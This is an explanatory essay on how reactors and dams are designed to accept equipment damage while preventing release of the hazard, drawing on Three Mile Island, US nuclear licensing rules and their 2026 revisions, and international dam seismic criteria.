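# Accepting Damage but Not Release: How Safety-Critical Systems Are Designed to Fail Without Losing Containment

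## What it means to accept damage but not release

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, destroyed a reactor in March 1979 but released very little of the most dangerous material inside it. Engineers who build reactors, dams, pressure vessels, jet engines and transport casks often design for this outcome. Their standards allow an accident to ruin the equipment but require the hazard to stay inside. For example, a jet engine that loses a fan blade may wreck itself as long as its casing catches the pieces. Nuclear power has the fullest written record of these standards and the arguments about them.

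The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning on March 28, in a part of Unit 2 that holds no nuclear fuel. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the main feedwater pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which remove heat from the reactor's own cooling water. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and a relief valve opened to lower it, as designed, but then stuck open. Control room instruments showed the valve as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam.

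No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the core. The operators inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same circuit, and that level was high. Fearing that the circuit would overfill, they cut back the emergency cooling water. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level in the vessel dropped and the core overheated.

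For years nobody knew how badly the core at Three Mile Island was damaged. Walker's NRC-sponsored history, *Three Mile Island* (2004), traces how the estimate grew. A few days after the accident, NRC staff estimated from water samples that 2 to 15 per cent of the core was damaged and that any melting was insignificant. In the summer of 1982, engineers lowered a small camera into the core and found a void above a heap of rubble. By the late 1980s, samples indicated that about 70 per cent of the core was damaged and roughly half of it had melted.

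The plant had cost about $700 million and had been in commercial operation for three months. The reactor never ran again. The clean-up took nearly 12 years and cost about $973 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Cleanup*. Workers stood on a platform over the vessel and used long-handled tools to lift out about 100 tons of ruined fuel. About one per cent of the fuel and debris is still inside.

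Most of the radioactive material that escaped was noble gas, up to 13 million curies of it by Walker's account (the curie is an older unit of radioactivity). Noble gases barely react with anything, including the body. Iodine-131 was the greater worry because it collects in the thyroid gland. The core held an estimated 64 million curies of it, and fewer than 20 curies reached the atmosphere, less than one part in three million. The NRC puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem. A chest X-ray gives 6 millirem, and natural sources there give 100 to 125 a year. A person at the site boundary would have received less than 100 millirem.

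Researchers have disagreed about the accident's health effects. A University of North Carolina team concluded in 1997 that it had raised rates of leukaemia and lung cancer. A University of Pittsburgh team that followed 32,135 nearby residents through 1998 found almost no difference between the observed and expected numbers of cancers, and Walker treats that as the stronger evidence.

The containment building, a sealed structure of steel and concrete around the reactor, did not fail, but this only partly explains the limited release. Most of the iodine had also formed compounds that dissolved in water or had stuck to metal surfaces. Experts had not counted on this, and later experiments suggested that another accident might release more. "The containment held" is a fair summary, but it describes the building better than the whole plant, because some radioactive water and gas reached the auxiliary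 building next door, where clean-up crews had to repair leaks in the waste gas system.

### Two limits for one accident

A **damage limit** is the most harm to the equipment that a criterion allows in a given event. A **containment limit** is the most of the hazard that the criterion allows to escape in that event. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US reactors before the NRC, issued an interim rule for accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The rule set a damage limit of 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 Celsius) on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. Under this limit, the fuel may be damaged beyond reuse, but the core may not melt.

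By that measure, the small release at Three Mile Island was not an example of the standards working as written, because the damage went far past anything the designers had meant to allow. Beckner, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Containment Performance Improvement Program* that US containments were built, with some margin, for accidents that might damage some of the fuel but would not threaten the reactor vessel. In 1979 containment depended on that margin. The vessel also survived, although nobody had designed it for the heat of a melting core. The first molten fuel to reach the bottom met a little remaining water and hardened into a crust, which shielded the steel from the molten fuel that followed. Researchers spent five years and $9 million studying how close the vessel had come to failing, but could not determine the answer.

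Damage and release have separate limits because different people bear the harm. Damage falls mostly on the owner, who chose to build the plant, stood to profit from it and could insure it. At Three Mile Island, the owner's shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two-thirds of the clean-up bill. A release harms neighbours who made no such choice, and money may not repair the harm. The usual comparison is the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, where the reactor had no containment building able to withstand a severe accident. About a fifth of the reactor's iodine-131 escaped, an estimated 7 million curies. The authorities permanently resettled about 130,000 people, and doctors found some 1,800 cases of childhood thyroid cancer in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia between 1990 and 1999.

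Outsiders also bear some of the loss when a plant is destroyed. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in 1981 that the utility's customers had already paid $202 million extra for replacement electricity. The federal Department of Energy, the rest of the power industry, two state governments, and Japan's government and nuclear industry contributed the third of the clean-up money that did not come from the owner's side. The loss to outsiders is mostly financial, though, and a society can spread a financial loss among its members afterwards, which it cannot do with the contamination of a town.

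Having separate limits for damage and release also lets different parties set them. How much to spend on protecting the equipment is largely a business decision, and an owner may reasonably accept losing a plant in a very unlikely accident. But the owner has no right to accept a release on the neighbours' behalf, so a regulator sets the containment limit. The owner still has a stake in meeting that limit, since a large release at Three Mile Island could have cost the company both reactors. Unit 1, which was undamaged, went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Site Facts* records an effort since 2024 to license it to run again, until at least 2054.

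### What a reactor must survive, and with what

Both limits are meaningful only for a specified accident. The **design basis** is the stated set of conditions and failures that a system must be shown to withstand, along with the values used to design it. A **design basis accident** is a postulated accident that determines what the safety equipment must be able to do. *No Undue Risk*, an NRC history of US reactor regulation, defines it as an accident that a plant must withstand without losing the safety systems that protect the public. The NRC calls an accident "beyond design basis" if it is possible but the designers judged it too unlikely to consider fully.

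The **initiating event** of an accident is the first failure or disturbance, which at Three Mile Island was the loss of the feedwater pumps. The **event sequence** is that event together with the later successes and failures of the systems that respond to it. The reactor shut itself down and the relief valve opened successfully, but the valve then failed to close. The emergency cooling started, but the operators throttled it. If the valve had closed, the same initiating event would have led to a routine shutdown. A designer who plans only for initiating events will therefore miss most of what determines the outcome.

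A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. A running reactor gets its heat from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Control rods can stop fission within seconds by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it, but they cannot stop the radioactive fragments of the split atoms from decaying and giving off heat. Engineers call this decay heat. At the moment of shutdown, it is about 7 per cent of the reactor's previous power. Unit 2 could produce 900 megawatts of electricity, which takes roughly 2,700 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat on shutdown from full power would be nearly 190 megawatts. Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. Even at one per cent, some hours later, it would boil away more than ten litres of water every second. If no one replaces that water, the core uncovers and can melt even though fission has stopped.

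Between the radioactive material and the public stand four successive barriers:

- **The fuel.** The uranium is in hard ceramic pellets, which trap much of the radioactive material where it forms.
- **The cladding.** Thin metal tubes, usually of a zirconium alloy, enclose the pellets.
- **The coolant boundary.** This is the closed circuit of pipes and pumps, together with the reactor vessel, whose steel is three to ten inches thick.
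- **The containment building.** It surrounds the whole circuit and can stand as high as twenty storeys.

The accident at Three Mile Island breached the first three barriers, leaving only the containment building. About half the fuel melted, the cladding failed through much of the core, and a valve stuck open, which left a hole in the coolant boundary even though the reactor vessel stayed intact.

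The barriers are part of a wider approach called **defence in depth**, which uses several layers of protection, intended to be independent, so that safety doesn't depend on any single layer. Some layers make an accident less likely, and others limit the harm once one has begun. In practice, the layers may still share a weakness. One stuck valve and one misread gauge defeated three barriers because all three depended on the same water supply.

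### The two conditions

Accepting damage while forbidding release makes sense only if two conditions hold. The first is that the accepted damage must not itself break the containment. Molten fuel from a wrecked reactor core might melt through the vessel and the concrete floor, a scenario engineers nicknamed the China syndrome. It might also fall into water and cause a steam explosion. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can burn or explode.

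Hydrogen burned inside the containment building at Three Mile Island, and the building withstood it. *Analysis of the Three Mile Island (TMI-2) hydrogen burn* reconstructs the event from temperature and pressure records: the gas had mixed evenly into the containment air to an average of 7.9 per cent, and about 319 kilograms of it burned in some 12 seconds. Walker reports that reactor experts later concluded there would have been "little chance" of an uncontrolled release even if the vessel had failed. It is uncertain how far this holds for other plants. A smaller building has less room for the same amount of gas, and the NRC describes one relatively small American type, the Mark I, as susceptible to damage from burning gas in accidents that harm the fuel.

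The second condition is that whatever the containment needs to work must survive the accident. A containment building relies on equipment as well as thick walls. In the safety report for Unit 1, the chapter *Engineered Safeguards* lists maintaining the integrity of the reactor building among the purposes of the plant's emergency systems, alongside keeping the core intact. Some of the equipment sits inside the building, in the heat and steam of the accident. *Lessons learned from hydrogen generation and burning during the TMI-2 event* found that fairly simple enclosures or insulation can protect such equipment from a hydrogen burn, but someone must foresee the burn and install them beforehand.

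The second condition is the more disputed of the two, and the dispute predates the accident. In the early years of commercial nuclear power, Walker writes, designers were confident that the containment building would prevent a massive release even if the core melted through its vessel. Reactors then grew much larger and produced more decay heat. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the AEC that a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of containment if the emergency core cooling systems, which supply water to a core that has lost its normal coolant, did not perform as designed. The containment building, intended as the last barrier if other systems failed, now depended on one of those systems working.

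The AEC responded by concentrating on making the cooling dependable, but it had little evidence that the cooling was. In tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a nine-inch model core electrically, let its water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water out, and about 90 per cent of it left through the break that had drained the model. The AEC fairly objected that a nine-inch core is a poor copy of a twelve-foot one. It was harder to explain why the methods used to predict how real reactors would behave had not predicted this result. At public hearings that opened in January 1972, some of the AEC's own staff and laboratory researchers shared the critics' doubts. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations" that no full-scale experiment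 had checked.

Engineers can test whether a building will bear a given pressure by loading it or a model of it. It is harder to show that pumps, valves, power supplies and operators will all do their part when something else has already gone badly wrong, partly because that claim covers a whole plant and its staff rather than one structure. In the hearings, both sides argued mainly over whether emergency water would reach the core. Seven years later, at Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling was delivering water when the operators, misled by their instruments, turned it down.

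## Choosing the failures the design must survive

The designers of Three Mile Island, like other reactor designers of the time, sized its emergency cooling for the sudden break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. The system could have coped with a far larger leak than the one that destroyed the core in 1979, when water escaped through one stuck valve.

Engineers can choose the accidents in a design basis in two ways. They can use judgement to pick one severe event and design for it, expecting the design to cover lesser events too. Or they can estimate how often each possible event would happen per year and set the strictest requirements for the more frequent ones. US reactor regulation began with judgement and has been moving towards frequency estimates for decades.

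The choice of failures affects cost as well as safety because it determines which equipment counts as "safety-related", the NRC's label for parts that must work in a design basis event. Owners must buy, test and document those parts to the strictest standards.

### The worst accident anyone finds credible

The physicist Edward Teller chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's Reactor Safeguards Committee from 1947 to 1949. The committee required each reactor's planner to describe the worst accident he could imagine and the safety equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse, and if they came up with a plausible accident that the planner had missed, they judged his analysis inadequate. Teller's account appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a guide for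 reactor designers that opens with a short history of the practice.

The event identified this way became known as the maximum credible accident. For water-cooled reactors, the standard example was a break of the largest pipe. Dam engineers use an equivalent, the maximum credible earthquake, which is the strongest shaking they judge the known faults around a site could produce.

A bounding event of this kind has three advantages. Designers can use it without statistics, which mattered when there were only a handful of reactors in the world. A building that can hold the steam from the largest pipe break can also hold the steam from a smaller one, including breaks that nobody thought to list. Outsiders can challenge the choice by describing a worse event that could plausibly happen, without following a long calculation.

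Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff wrote in 1959 that nobody could define a credible accident objectively, that trying brought "some sense of futility and frustration", and that no one could be sure of having examined every accident. He still thought it worthwhile to look for them, because doing so often made a plant safer. He added that the plants finally approved had enough safeguards against every really credible accident to keep the calculated harm to the public acceptable. But the calculation assumed that these safeguards would work.

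Three Mile Island exposed another weakness, which is that a design event can be the worst in one respect and still not cover the accident that actually happens. The largest pipe break drains the circuit fastest, but a smaller leak can be harder for operators to diagnose. The slow leak through the valve made the system look overfilled, so the operators turned the cooling down. A huge break would have been hard to mistake for an overfilled system.

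The AEC and then the NRC turned individual judgements about which accidents to analyse into lists. A 1966 guide gave applicants examples, and in 1975 the NRC issued its Standard Review Plan, a manual for staff reviewing water-cooled reactors. Its Chapter 15 is still the usual source of design basis events. Lists make reviews quicker and more consistent, but they encourage designers to check which listed events apply to a plant rather than look for missing ones.

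The NRC's 2026 guide therefore tells designers to start from scratch. A team of at least three people searches for initiating events, works out the sequences that could follow each one, and sorts them into categories. The team compares its results with existing lists only after finishing these steps. The advice came partly from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert panel that succeeded Teller's committee. In a 2019 letter, the panel warned against believing that new designs are perfect and suggested that designers ask how they could make their own system fail.

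The newer method also still relies on judgement. After sorting the sequences into groups, the team picks a few bounding cases from each to analyse, choosing those that place the greatest demands on the safety equipment.

### Sorting events by yearly frequency

The best-known frequency scheme in US practice comes from the Licensing Modernization Project, which produced guidance for reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, such as gas or molten salt. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published it in 2019 and the NRC endorsed it in 2020. Its use is voluntary. It sorts whole event sequences, so the frequency that matters is that of the initiating event together with everything that then works or fails. Grabaskas, Chen and Denning (2022), in *The Regulatory Treatment of Low Frequency External Events*, give the bands:

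- More often than 1 in 100 a year: anticipated operational occurrences, which a plant may well experience.
- From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year: design basis events.
- From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 million a year: beyond design basis events.

An event with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has about a 45 per cent chance of happening at least once in 60 years of operation. If the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, the 60-year chance is about 0.6 per cent, but the event would still happen roughly once a century across a fleet of 100 reactors with the same risk.

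Under this scheme, design basis accidents are a stricter version of the design basis events. The analyst takes a sequence from the middle band and repeats the analysis, assuming that only safety-related equipment is available. This excludes an ordinary pump, even if it would probably have helped in a real accident.

The main argument for frequency is that designers can apply it to a reactor nobody has built before. A list of pipe breaks is little help with a reactor cooled by molten salt at low pressure, but its designers can still ask what might go wrong and how often. A numerical threshold also makes disagreements more specific. Two engineers may struggle to settle whether an accident is credible, but they can check maintenance records if they disagree about whether a valve sticks once in 1,000 operations or once in 10,000.

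There may be no records of very rare events. Grabaskas and colleagues, working for Argonne National Laboratory, point out that an earthquake or flood at the bottom of the lowest frequency band is more severe than anything in the historical data. Estimates become very uncertain at that level, and the scheme uses the 95th percentile of the estimated frequency, a deliberately high figure. If the best estimate for an event is 1 in 50,000 a year, but analysts are 95 per cent confident only that it is below 1 in 5,000, the event counts as a design basis event. This caution is reasonable, but it means that an event's class may depend more on how uncertain its frequency is than on how often it happens.

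Rare natural hazards also tend to break many things at once. Plant equipment may survive earthquakes up to a certain strength and then fail almost completely in slightly stronger ones. Engineers call this a cliff edge, and they can't tell which frequency band it falls in without knowing how often the stronger earthquakes occur. Grabaskas and colleagues warn that, depending on the band, a plant could need changes or a site could be ruled out.

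Frequency thresholds also depend on more judgement than they appear to. In 1997 the NRC advised that new reactors should withstand ground shaking that, by the median estimate, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded each year. It derived this figure by calculating how rare the design earthquakes of existing plants were at 28 sites, so the threshold carried over what earlier designers had thought prudent.

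Designers can get round the missing data by combining the two approaches. The NRC lets applicants choose a design earthquake at a frequency for which the evidence is fairly good, and show that the plant would very probably survive shaking 1.67 times as strong. No one has to estimate how often the stronger earthquake happens, but the factor is itself a judgement. NRC staff had recommended 2 and the industry's research institute 1.5, and the Commission settled on 1.67.

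### Part 53 and the reliability of equipment

Since April 2026, applicants for U.S. reactor licenses have been able to use Part 53 of the federal regulations, a rule built around event sequences, instead of the older Parts 50 and 52. Under Part 53, they must support their choice of events with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of accident sequences, or with another systematic study of risk.

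The definitions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, classify sequences by likelihood, which they describe in words. An anticipated sequence is expected to occur at least once in the life of the plant. An unlikely sequence is not expected in that time but is "infrequent rather than rare", and a very unlikely sequence is rare. All three definitions account for the expected response of every part of the plant, whether or not it is safety-related.

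Design basis accidents, which are defined separately, are postulated event sequences used to set what safety-related equipment must be able to do. They are "based on the capabilities and reliabilities" of that equipment. The definition links capability to mitigating a sequence and reliability to preventing one. A cooling pump's capability is how much water it can deliver once it starts, and its reliability is how dependably it starts.

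The mention of reliability changes how designers establish the design basis. Teller's committee began with an accident and asked what equipment would deal with it. Under Part 53, the accidents and the equipment depend on each other, since the equipment has to suit the accidents, but its reliability affects which accidents are likely enough to count. In its 2026 guide, the NRC accepts this and tells designers to reconsider both repeatedly as the design matures.

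Such a loop is acceptable if the reliability figures are sound. If they are too optimistic, the equipment looks more reliable than it is, and the accidents that would test it look too rare to consider. Part 53's definition of defence in depth offers some protection because it rules out relying on any single layer, "no matter how robust".

### The proposal of July 2026

Most existing US reactors hold licences under Part 50, where the terminology is less clear. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule published in July 2026, explains that Part 50 uses "design basis events" to determine which equipment is safety-related but never defines the phrase for that purpose. Part 50 doesn't define "beyond design basis event" either. The proposal would add both definitions.

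The NRC gives three main reasons. First, Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, directed it to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" where feasible, so that safety assessments focus on credible and realistic risks. Second, the usual list in the Standard Review Plan suits large water-cooled reactors and may not suit other designs well. Third, experience had shown that some accidents deserve attention but not the full treatment given to design basis events.

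The agency's examples of such accidents are a station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, and an anticipated transient without scram, in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically after a common disturbance. Neither was in the original design basis. The NRC added separate rules for both after operating experience and risk studies showed that they mattered. It considered classing such accidents as design basis events in the new proposal, but concluded that the existing rules covered them adequately.

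The proposal's numbers are in an accompanying draft guide, DG-1454, and the ACRS describes them in its July letter to the NRC's chairman, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). DG-1454 uses only the frequency of the initiating event and, like the Licensing Modernization scheme, takes a high estimate of it, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound.

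| Yearly frequency | Licensing Modernization (whole sequence) | DG-1454 (initiating event only) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | Anticipated operational occurrence | Design basis event |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | Design basis event | Design basis event |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Beyond design basis event | Beyond design basis event |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million | Beyond design basis event | Not credible |
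| Below 1 in 2 million | Below the lowest band | Not credible |

For a design basis event, applicants would use the traditional conservative methods to show that the safety-related equipment can handle the event. For a beyond design basis event, they could assume realistic conditions and also rely on ordinary equipment that the initiating event had not disabled. They would still have to show adequate defence in depth and check for cliff edges. Events that are not credible would need no analysis unless another regulation required it.

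That exception keeps some of the old bounding events in place. A separate regulation requires applicants to analyse the loss of coolant, for instance, so they could not exclude a large pipe break just because they calculated that it was rare. They would also still have to assume a substantial release of radioactive material, which in a water-cooled reactor means a release into the containment building, and could count only on safety-related features to limit the harm. But the proposal would no longer require them to analyse the ejection or dropping of a control rod, and they could propose a different accident to test the systems that control the nuclear reaction.

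The NRC decided against sorting by event sequence, the method used in the Licensing Modernization scheme, because working out the frequencies of sequences usually takes a full risk assessment, which Part 50 does not require. NRC staff wanted numerical thresholds "without adding regulatory burden". The frequency of an initiating event is also often easier to support with evidence, because a fleet of reactors may lose a feedwater pump many times but will seldom, if ever, experience a particular chain of three or four failures.

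### One accident, sorted both ways

Suppose that some fault disturbs a reactor once in 1,000 years of operation, and that the reactor should then shut down automatically. Suppose also that the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The frequency of the fault followed by a failed shutdown is

1/1,000 per year × 1/100,000 = 1/100,000,000 per year,

or once in 100 million years.

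An analyst who sorts by sequence classifies the successful and failed shutdowns separately. The shutdown nearly always works, and the sequence in which it does has a frequency of almost exactly 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes it a design basis event under Licensing Modernization. The sequence in which the shutdown fails has a frequency 50 times lower than the bottom of the lowest band. Designers would normally leave it out of the detailed analysis, but they may still have to consider it if it reveals a cliff edge or a weakness in defence in depth.

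The answer is less definite under Part 53, because its definitions contain no numbers. The successful shutdown would be classed as an unlikely sequence. The failed shutdown would probably be classed as very unlikely, since the NRC guide says that designers should assign every sequence they identify to a category and eliminate none.

An analyst following DG-1454 considers only the fault itself, so a fault expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year is a design basis event whatever happens next. The analyst must then use conservative assumptions to show that safety-related equipment can handle it. One of these is the **single failure criterion**, the rule that a safety function must still be performed if any one component fails in addition to the initiating event. Shutdown systems have backup components and channels so that they can meet this rule. The shutdown system is therefore a **credited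 system**, one that the safety analysis assumes will work during the accident, and the analysis does not include its complete failure.

The separate rule on failed shutdowns covers only part of this gap. It applies to disturbances expected during a plant's life, which excludes one that happens once in 1,000 years. For a more common disturbance, the rule would treat the failed shutdown as a beyond design basis event, however low its calculated frequency. Equipment installed to satisfy the rule might also help after the rarer fault.

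The two sorting methods therefore use the assumed reliability of the shutdown system at different points. In sorting by sequence, it is one of the two numbers multiplied together, so changing it can change the classification. If the system really failed once in 2,000 demands, the sequence's frequency would rise to 1 in 2 million a year, putting it in the beyond design basis band. If the system failed once in 10, the sequence would be a design basis event. In sorting by initiating event, the reliability doesn't affect the classification. The analyst takes it into account afterwards, by crediting the system and in effect treating its chance of complete failure as zero.

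A mistake about the shutdown system can go unnoticed with either method. In the sequence method, an analyst who overestimates the system's reliability will discard an accident that belongs in the analysis. An analyst using DG-1454 does not have to state a reliability figure, so a reviewer may have nothing to challenge. I think the sequence method is better in this respect because the analyst writes the assumption down, but only if somebody checks the figure.

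The multiplication also assumes that the shutdown system is no more likely to fail after this fault than at any other time. A **common-cause failure**, in which one cause disables several systems at once, violates this assumption. If the initiating event is an earthquake strong enough to jam the control rods, the probability that shutdown fails may be close to one. The sequence would then happen nearly once in 1,000 years, about 100,000 times more often than the simple calculation gives.

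Sorting by initiating event also has a weakness, because someone has to decide where one event ends and another begins. Suppose a type of pipe leak happens once in 5,000 years, which makes it a design basis event. An analyst who divided it into four equally likely leaks at different places would have four events, each happening once in 20,000 years and all beyond the design basis. Adding a second, independent failure to the description of an event also lowers its frequency. DG-1454 covers how analysts group events, and it limits when they may include an independent failure of ordinary equipment. The ACRS asked the NRC to explain the purpose of those limits more clearly.

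### Review and objections

The ACRS called the approach to thresholds "viable" and supported the wider proposal at a high level, but it also had substantial criticisms. Risk depends on consequences as well as frequency, so the committee suggested adding limits on consequences within each category, as the Licensing Modernization scheme does. Without these limits, two equally rare events could receive the same treatment even if one would do far more harm.

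The committee also expected the terms to cause confusion. "Design basis event" would mean an initiating event in DG-1454 but a sequence in Licensing Modernization, and the two would use different cut-offs. "Design basis accident" would remain undefined in Part 50. So in the worked example, an engineer could truthfully report that the plant had been analysed for all its design basis events without making clear whether anyone had considered a failed shutdown.

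The most serious criticism concerned new types of reactor. DG-1454 treats compliance with Part 50 as enough to ensure adequate defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed for the large water-cooled reactors Part 50 was written for, but did not find this evident for other types. The rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns came from experience with water-cooled plants. A reactor with a different coolant may have equally important weaknesses that no special rule covers because no one has discovered them yet. The committee thought such designs would need a separate assessment of defence in depth.

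Eleven state attorneys general went further and asked the NRC to withdraw the whole proposal. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they argued that 45 days was too short a time to comment on such a long and complex rule, particularly with other major proposals open at the same time. They noted that the NRC had eventually allowed 120 days for the 211-page proposal that became Part 53. The July document was more than 550 pages long, and the agency refused every request for an extension.

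The attorneys general also objected to giving companies more say over which equipment needs strict oversight, especially for new reactors with little operating data. Their objection concerned construction and quality assurance, but it applies to event frequencies too, because a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year is "data-backed" only if there are data on how often the events being sorted occur.

Some supporters of new reactors shared the concern about speed. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours advanced nuclear power, asked for another 30 days. Its president, Judi Greenwald, saw many potential benefits in the NRC's new rules but urged the agency to make sure they worked together coherently. The ACRS had also warned that the breadth and pace of the changes could produce contradictions.

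The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended the proposal as a way to give applicants more options. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he said the agency did not want to force new technologies into frameworks that no longer suited them. New applications under Parts 50 and 52 would have to use the definitions if they were submitted at least 180 days after a final rule took effect. Existing licence holders could choose whether to adopt them.

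Comments on the proposed rule closed on August 31, 2026, the date announced in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) said the final rule was expected in December, while Nieh had spoken of a Commission review around the end of the year or early in 2027. The proposal was still pending on October 22, when the NRC finalised a different rule, on the use of government test data. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order.

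The NRC is also changing the role of the ACRS, the committee that reviewed the thresholds. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports a November rule that concentrates the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies. The committee should therefore still examine novel designs, whose lists of possible failures are most likely to be incomplete.

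## Writing the damage limit and the containment limit

Once designers have chosen the events a system must survive, they must decide how much damage each one may cause and how much of the hazard may escape. Dam engineers, for example, check a dam against two earthquakes, one that its owner should expect and one that will probably never happen, and set a different requirement for each.

### Dams

The operating basis earthquake is the smaller of the two. *Selecting Seismic Parameters for Large Dams* (2010), guidelines from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), recommends that the dam and its equipment keep working after this earthquake, with only minor, easily repaired damage. Engineers often choose shaking with a return period of 145 years, which has about a 50 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century.

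The safety evaluation earthquake is the larger of the two earthquakes used in designing a dam. For a dam whose failure would threaten many people, it is either the maximum credible earthquake or shaking with a very long return period, such as 10,000 years. Shaking that rare has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in a century. ICOLD accepts damage from it, "even extensive", as long as the dam does not release its water uncontrollably.

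ICOLD describes the smaller earthquake as an economic criterion and therefore negotiable, since an owner who designs for weaker shaking mostly risks a larger repair bill. It describes the larger one as non-negotiable. In the National Academies' *Proposed Earthquake Criteria*, a US committee made much the same distinction and argued for strictness because an earthquake can break a dam when there is no flood, so that the dam's failure causes all of the flooding, whereas a flood big enough to break a dam would have done a lot of harm anyway.

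The required outcome is the same for every dam, but the size of the earthquake used in the design depends on how serious the consequences of failure would be. ICOLD lets engineers use shaking with an annual chance of 1 in 3,000 for dams whose failure would have moderate consequences, and 1 in 1,000 where the consequences would be low.

Wieland, in *Seismic Design and Performance Criteria for Large Storage Dams*, gives more detail on how much damage is acceptable. He chaired the ICOLD committee that revised the guidelines. After the safety evaluation earthquake the body of the dam may have cracked, deformed and begun to leak, provided it is stable and does not let out enough water to flood the land downstream. For embankment dams, which are made of earth or rock and usually have a watertight core, he lists three limits that engineers can calculate:

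- The reservoir must still be lower than the top of the core.
- At least half the original thickness of the filter layers must remain. These layers stop seeping water from carrying the core away grain by grain.
- The slopes must still be strong enough not to slide.

Each limit guards against a way of losing the reservoir after the shaking has stopped.

The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China damaged 1,803 dams and reservoirs, including four dams more than 100 metres high, and ICOLD reports that none of the dams failed. This is encouraging, but ICOLD warns that in several past earthquakes the affected dams were far from the source or had low reservoirs. The exception among concrete dams is the Shih-Kang weir in Taiwan, which failed in 1999 when the fault beneath it moved.

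The gates and outlets have to meet a stricter standard than the dam body, because a cracked dam body can still hold back water but a gate has to move. Wieland's criteria allow them only minor distortion in the safety evaluation earthquake, and only if they still work properly. The same applies to their control panels, power supply and software.

A cracked dam with a full reservoir behind it is also not yet safe. Operators need to lower the water to take load off the damaged structure and let crews reach it. The US Army Corps of Engineers (1995) required that concrete dams still allow a controlled lowering of the reservoir after being damaged by the maximum credible earthquake.

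Repairs may take a long time to begin. After the Wenchuan earthquake, rockfalls blocked the roads and kept construction equipment away from several dams for months. Wieland therefore wants a damaged dam to be able to pass a moderate flood, of the size expected about once in 200 years. An embankment dam needs more capacity because it cannot tolerate water flowing over its top. If the earthquake jammed its gates, a storm weeks later could cause the release that the dam had at first prevented.

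The powerhouse, by contrast, only has to meet the ordinary building code, which typically means designing for an earthquake with a 475-year return period. This is a weaker standard than the one for a gate that may rarely open, even though the powerhouse earns the site's revenue.

ICOLD's guidelines are not quite consistent about whether outlets and gates must withstand the safety evaluation earthquake. The foreword and a later passage require this, but the definition of that earthquake only recommends it, "depending on the circumstances". An engineer who followed the weaker wording could build a dam that survived the earthquake but left no way to empty the reservoir.

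A criterion can also permit more damage than engineers can reliably calculate. The Corps of Engineers allows concrete to crack in the maximum credible earthquake, but its simpler calculation method treats concrete as perfectly elastic and becomes unreliable once serious cracking starts. The Corps therefore set the method's stress limit at that point, and acknowledged that the limit did not define how much damage was acceptable.

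### Reactors

Reactor designers use a similar grading, but with more than two steps. The NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* begin with expected disturbances, such as a turbine shutdown or a loss of outside power. During these disturbances, the fuel must stay within its specified design limits.

*Acceptance Criteria in DBA*, Krištof's training course for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives typical limits. No fuel may melt, and the pressure in the cooling circuit may not exceed about 110 per cent of the design pressure. Designers must also show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fuel rod has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a boiling crisis, in which a layer of steam insulates the rod from the water and causes it to overheat.

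After a loss of coolant, the limits allow much more:

- The cladding may reach 1,204 degrees Celsius (2,200 Fahrenheit).
- Oxidation may consume up to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction between cladding and steam may produce up to 1 per cent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding reacted.
- The core may change shape, but water must still be able to cool it.
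- There must be enough water to go on cooling it for a long time.

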